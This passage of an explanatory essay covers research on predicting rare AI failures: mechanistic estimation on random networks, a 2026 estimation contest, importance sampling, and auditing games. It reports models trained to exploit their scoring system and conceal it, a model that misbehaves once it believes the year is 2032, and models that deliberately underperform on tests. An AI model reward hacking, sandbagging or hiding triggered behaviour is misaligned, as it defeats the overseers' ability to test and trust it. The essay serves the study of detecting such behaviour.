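relative to the variance of the output, where c(K) depends only on K. In these units, the error from N random samples is 1/N. Width therefore reduces the error and depth increases it.

### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling if the network is wide enough. The number of operations needed to reach a squared error of ε² is proportional to n²/ε² for sampling and to n/ε² for their algorithm, where n is the network's width. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

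They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, giving the algorithm and sampling the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error, and with four, between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised the code.

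The results for rare events matter most for safety. If an event has a small probability p, the typical error from N samples, as a fraction of p, is about

1/√(pN)

Estimating a probability of 1/N from N sample runs gives a typical relative error of 100%, no better than guessing zero. For a probability 100 times lower, the error is 1,000%. Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that a neuron in the last hidden layer would exceed 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, they got errors under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. Their algorithm did better than every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

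This works without finding any input that causes the event. But the event is crossing a simple threshold in a network with random weights, unlike those of a trained network.

### A contest between calculation and sampling

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to find better ways to predict the average activations of random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed limit on operations for each network.

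The first phase used networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers. The best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Many entrants replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. jamesrahenry's survey of the entries, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), reports that one team cut the error of cumulant propagation by 77%, but the error was still 7.94 times that of a rule with 66,048 spaced inputs. The same team did better by combining the two approaches, using a calculation of the first nine layers to correct its sampled answer, which reduced the final error by about 18%.

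For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues' conjectured formula holds with the same constant, the error of a third-order method should fall by a factor of 8³ = 512. The ranking did reverse, and 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that by 10 September an entrant using cumulant propagation had a public score about 200 times better than pure sampling. These scores were provisional because the prizes depended on a final run with new networks.

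So neither approach is better for random networks in general, and depth relative to width largely determines which one predicts better. The successful calculation was also partly empirical. One set of fourth-order terms would have taken too much computation, but 504aldo noticed that they were close to a multiple of the covariances. Fitting that multiple for each layer on eight example networks roughly halved the error. Why the pattern holds is an open question. The shortcut resembles the simplified equations that made numerical weather forecasting work.

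### From random networks to language models

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the distributions inside them stay close to Gaussian. Training can make a few higher-order terms very important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order terms would miss them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts random. The inductive step would be a method that updates the explanation each time training changes the weights, and nobody has one yet. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained.

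The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of describing a network's structure and using that description in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

ARC's earlier experiments used trained language models, but very small ones. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers and about a million weights. The inputs were random tokens, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next token. Each method had to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

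The best method that used internal information split each run's final activations into two parts, then combined the first part from one run with the second part from another. If the parts are independent, n runs give n² combinations, so a rare event can appear in a combination even if it occurred in no run. The method beat ordinary sampling, but it is only partly mechanistic because it starts from sample runs.

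Importance sampling did better still. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a trigger word appears in one input in 10,000, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of the inputs that contain it. The failure rate is one in 10 million, and 100,000 ordinary runs would probably include no failures. If the tester instead puts the word in half the inputs, about 50 runs fail. Each failure then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimate is

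50 × 0.0002/100,000 = 10^(−7)

which is correct. Hilton's versions used gradients, which are calculated from the weights, to find inputs that made the event likelier, so even the winning method was not purely a matter of watching outputs.

Importance sampling fails when nobody can produce the inputs that would trigger a failure. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. With a good estimator, testers could randomise the details they were unsure of and estimate the chance of a failure somewhere in that distribution, without writing one fully convincing article.

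### Do auditors do better with internal access?

Auditing games test methods for looking inside full-sized language models. One team gives a model a secret flaw, and others try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid admitting this. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

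All three teams with access succeeded and the one team without it failed, but four teams is a small sample. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one without it. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained direct clues, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on a larger scale, using an AI agent to investigate 56 models with hidden behaviours. Tools that read the models' internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and analysed the replies. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, which sometimes failed to use their results.

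Another game tested whether investigators could spot models that deliberately did badly on some tests. The investigators had access to the models' internals and a weaker model for comparison, but could not reliably tell which models were underperforming deliberately. Training the models on a correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability. It also raised the scores of some models that had not been underperforming deliberately, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been.

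In all these games, somebody had planted a flaw that could be described in a sentence, and the investigators knew there might be one. Finding a flaw is also a different task from forecasting how often it will cause harm. The results support giving auditors internal access as an additional source of evidence, but they do not show that internal access works better than thorough testing.

### Is interpretability worth its cost?

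Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field had produced little of practical use after a decade of work. They think large models are too complex to compress into an explanation that a person could grasp. One piece of evidence came from Google DeepMind's research on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features. In March 2025 the researchers reported that a plain statistical classifier trained on the raw activations was better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests of a new kind, and they cut back their work on the tool.

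Hilton replies in *AlgZoo* that researchers who want full explanations have spent too much effort partly understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones. If so, the poor results partly reflect the choice of problems. But ARC chose small problems and still could not fully explain the network with 432 weights, which suggests that the choice of problems is not the only difficulty.

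ARC's other answer is to drop the requirement that people can understand the explanation. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as long and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce an accurate estimate. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about complexity, but it has not yet produced a useful forecast for a large trained model. DeepMind's finding counts more against one tool than against internal methods in general, because the classifier that beat it also used the model's activations.

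Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has replied differently, arguing that a mechanistic model can be wrong and still predict well. The small-swing pendulum formula is one example. Another is cumulant propagation, which treats activations as nearly normally distributed. This is false for any real network, but the method still gives useful estimates of rare events. An incomplete account of a language model might therefore be enough for some forecasts.

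The reply is sound but limited. The full pendulum equation shows where the simple formula fails, and nobody has an equally simple check for a language model. Researchers can instead test a proposed mechanism by changing the activations it involves and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This gives them many more chances to catch a mistake than watching ordinary behaviour, but a mechanism that passes may still fail to predict the output in situations that activate different parts of the network.

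### Predicting an agent without running it

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its result in fewer steps than the process takes. Running an AI agent may be such a process. Each action changes what the agent reads next, so the quickest way to find its thousandth action may be to run it for a thousand actions.

This is a good argument against forecasting exact sequences of actions, but a weaker one against forecasting rates, which safety teams mostly want. A process can also be irreducible in some parts and simple in others. *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 binary inputs, of which only the first ten affect the output, in no discernible pattern. All 1,024 combinations of those ten have to be checked, but anyone who knows that the other 90 inputs don't matter can get the exact average from those 1,024 runs. An estimate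 from the same number of random runs would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points.

Cryptography provides a stronger version of the objection. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so that no one could learn more by reading it, in any practical amount of time, than by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, looking inside would not help, even for estimating rates. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not do.

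Even a perfect method for reading weights would leave part of the forecast missing. The rate of a behaviour in use is

rate = Σ D(x) × P(behaviour | x)

where D(x) is the share of uses with input x. The weights determine the second factor but not the first. They don't show what users will ask, what a web page will contain, or how other companies' agents will respond. For an agent, D also depends on its own earlier actions.

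ARC proposes to learn D from data and to analyse only the model mechanistically. It argues that training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to deceive them, while nothing has shaped the world's inputs in that way. This argument is less convincing when attackers or other AI agents write the inputs. Learning D from data also brings back the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones, even if the analysis of the weights is exact.
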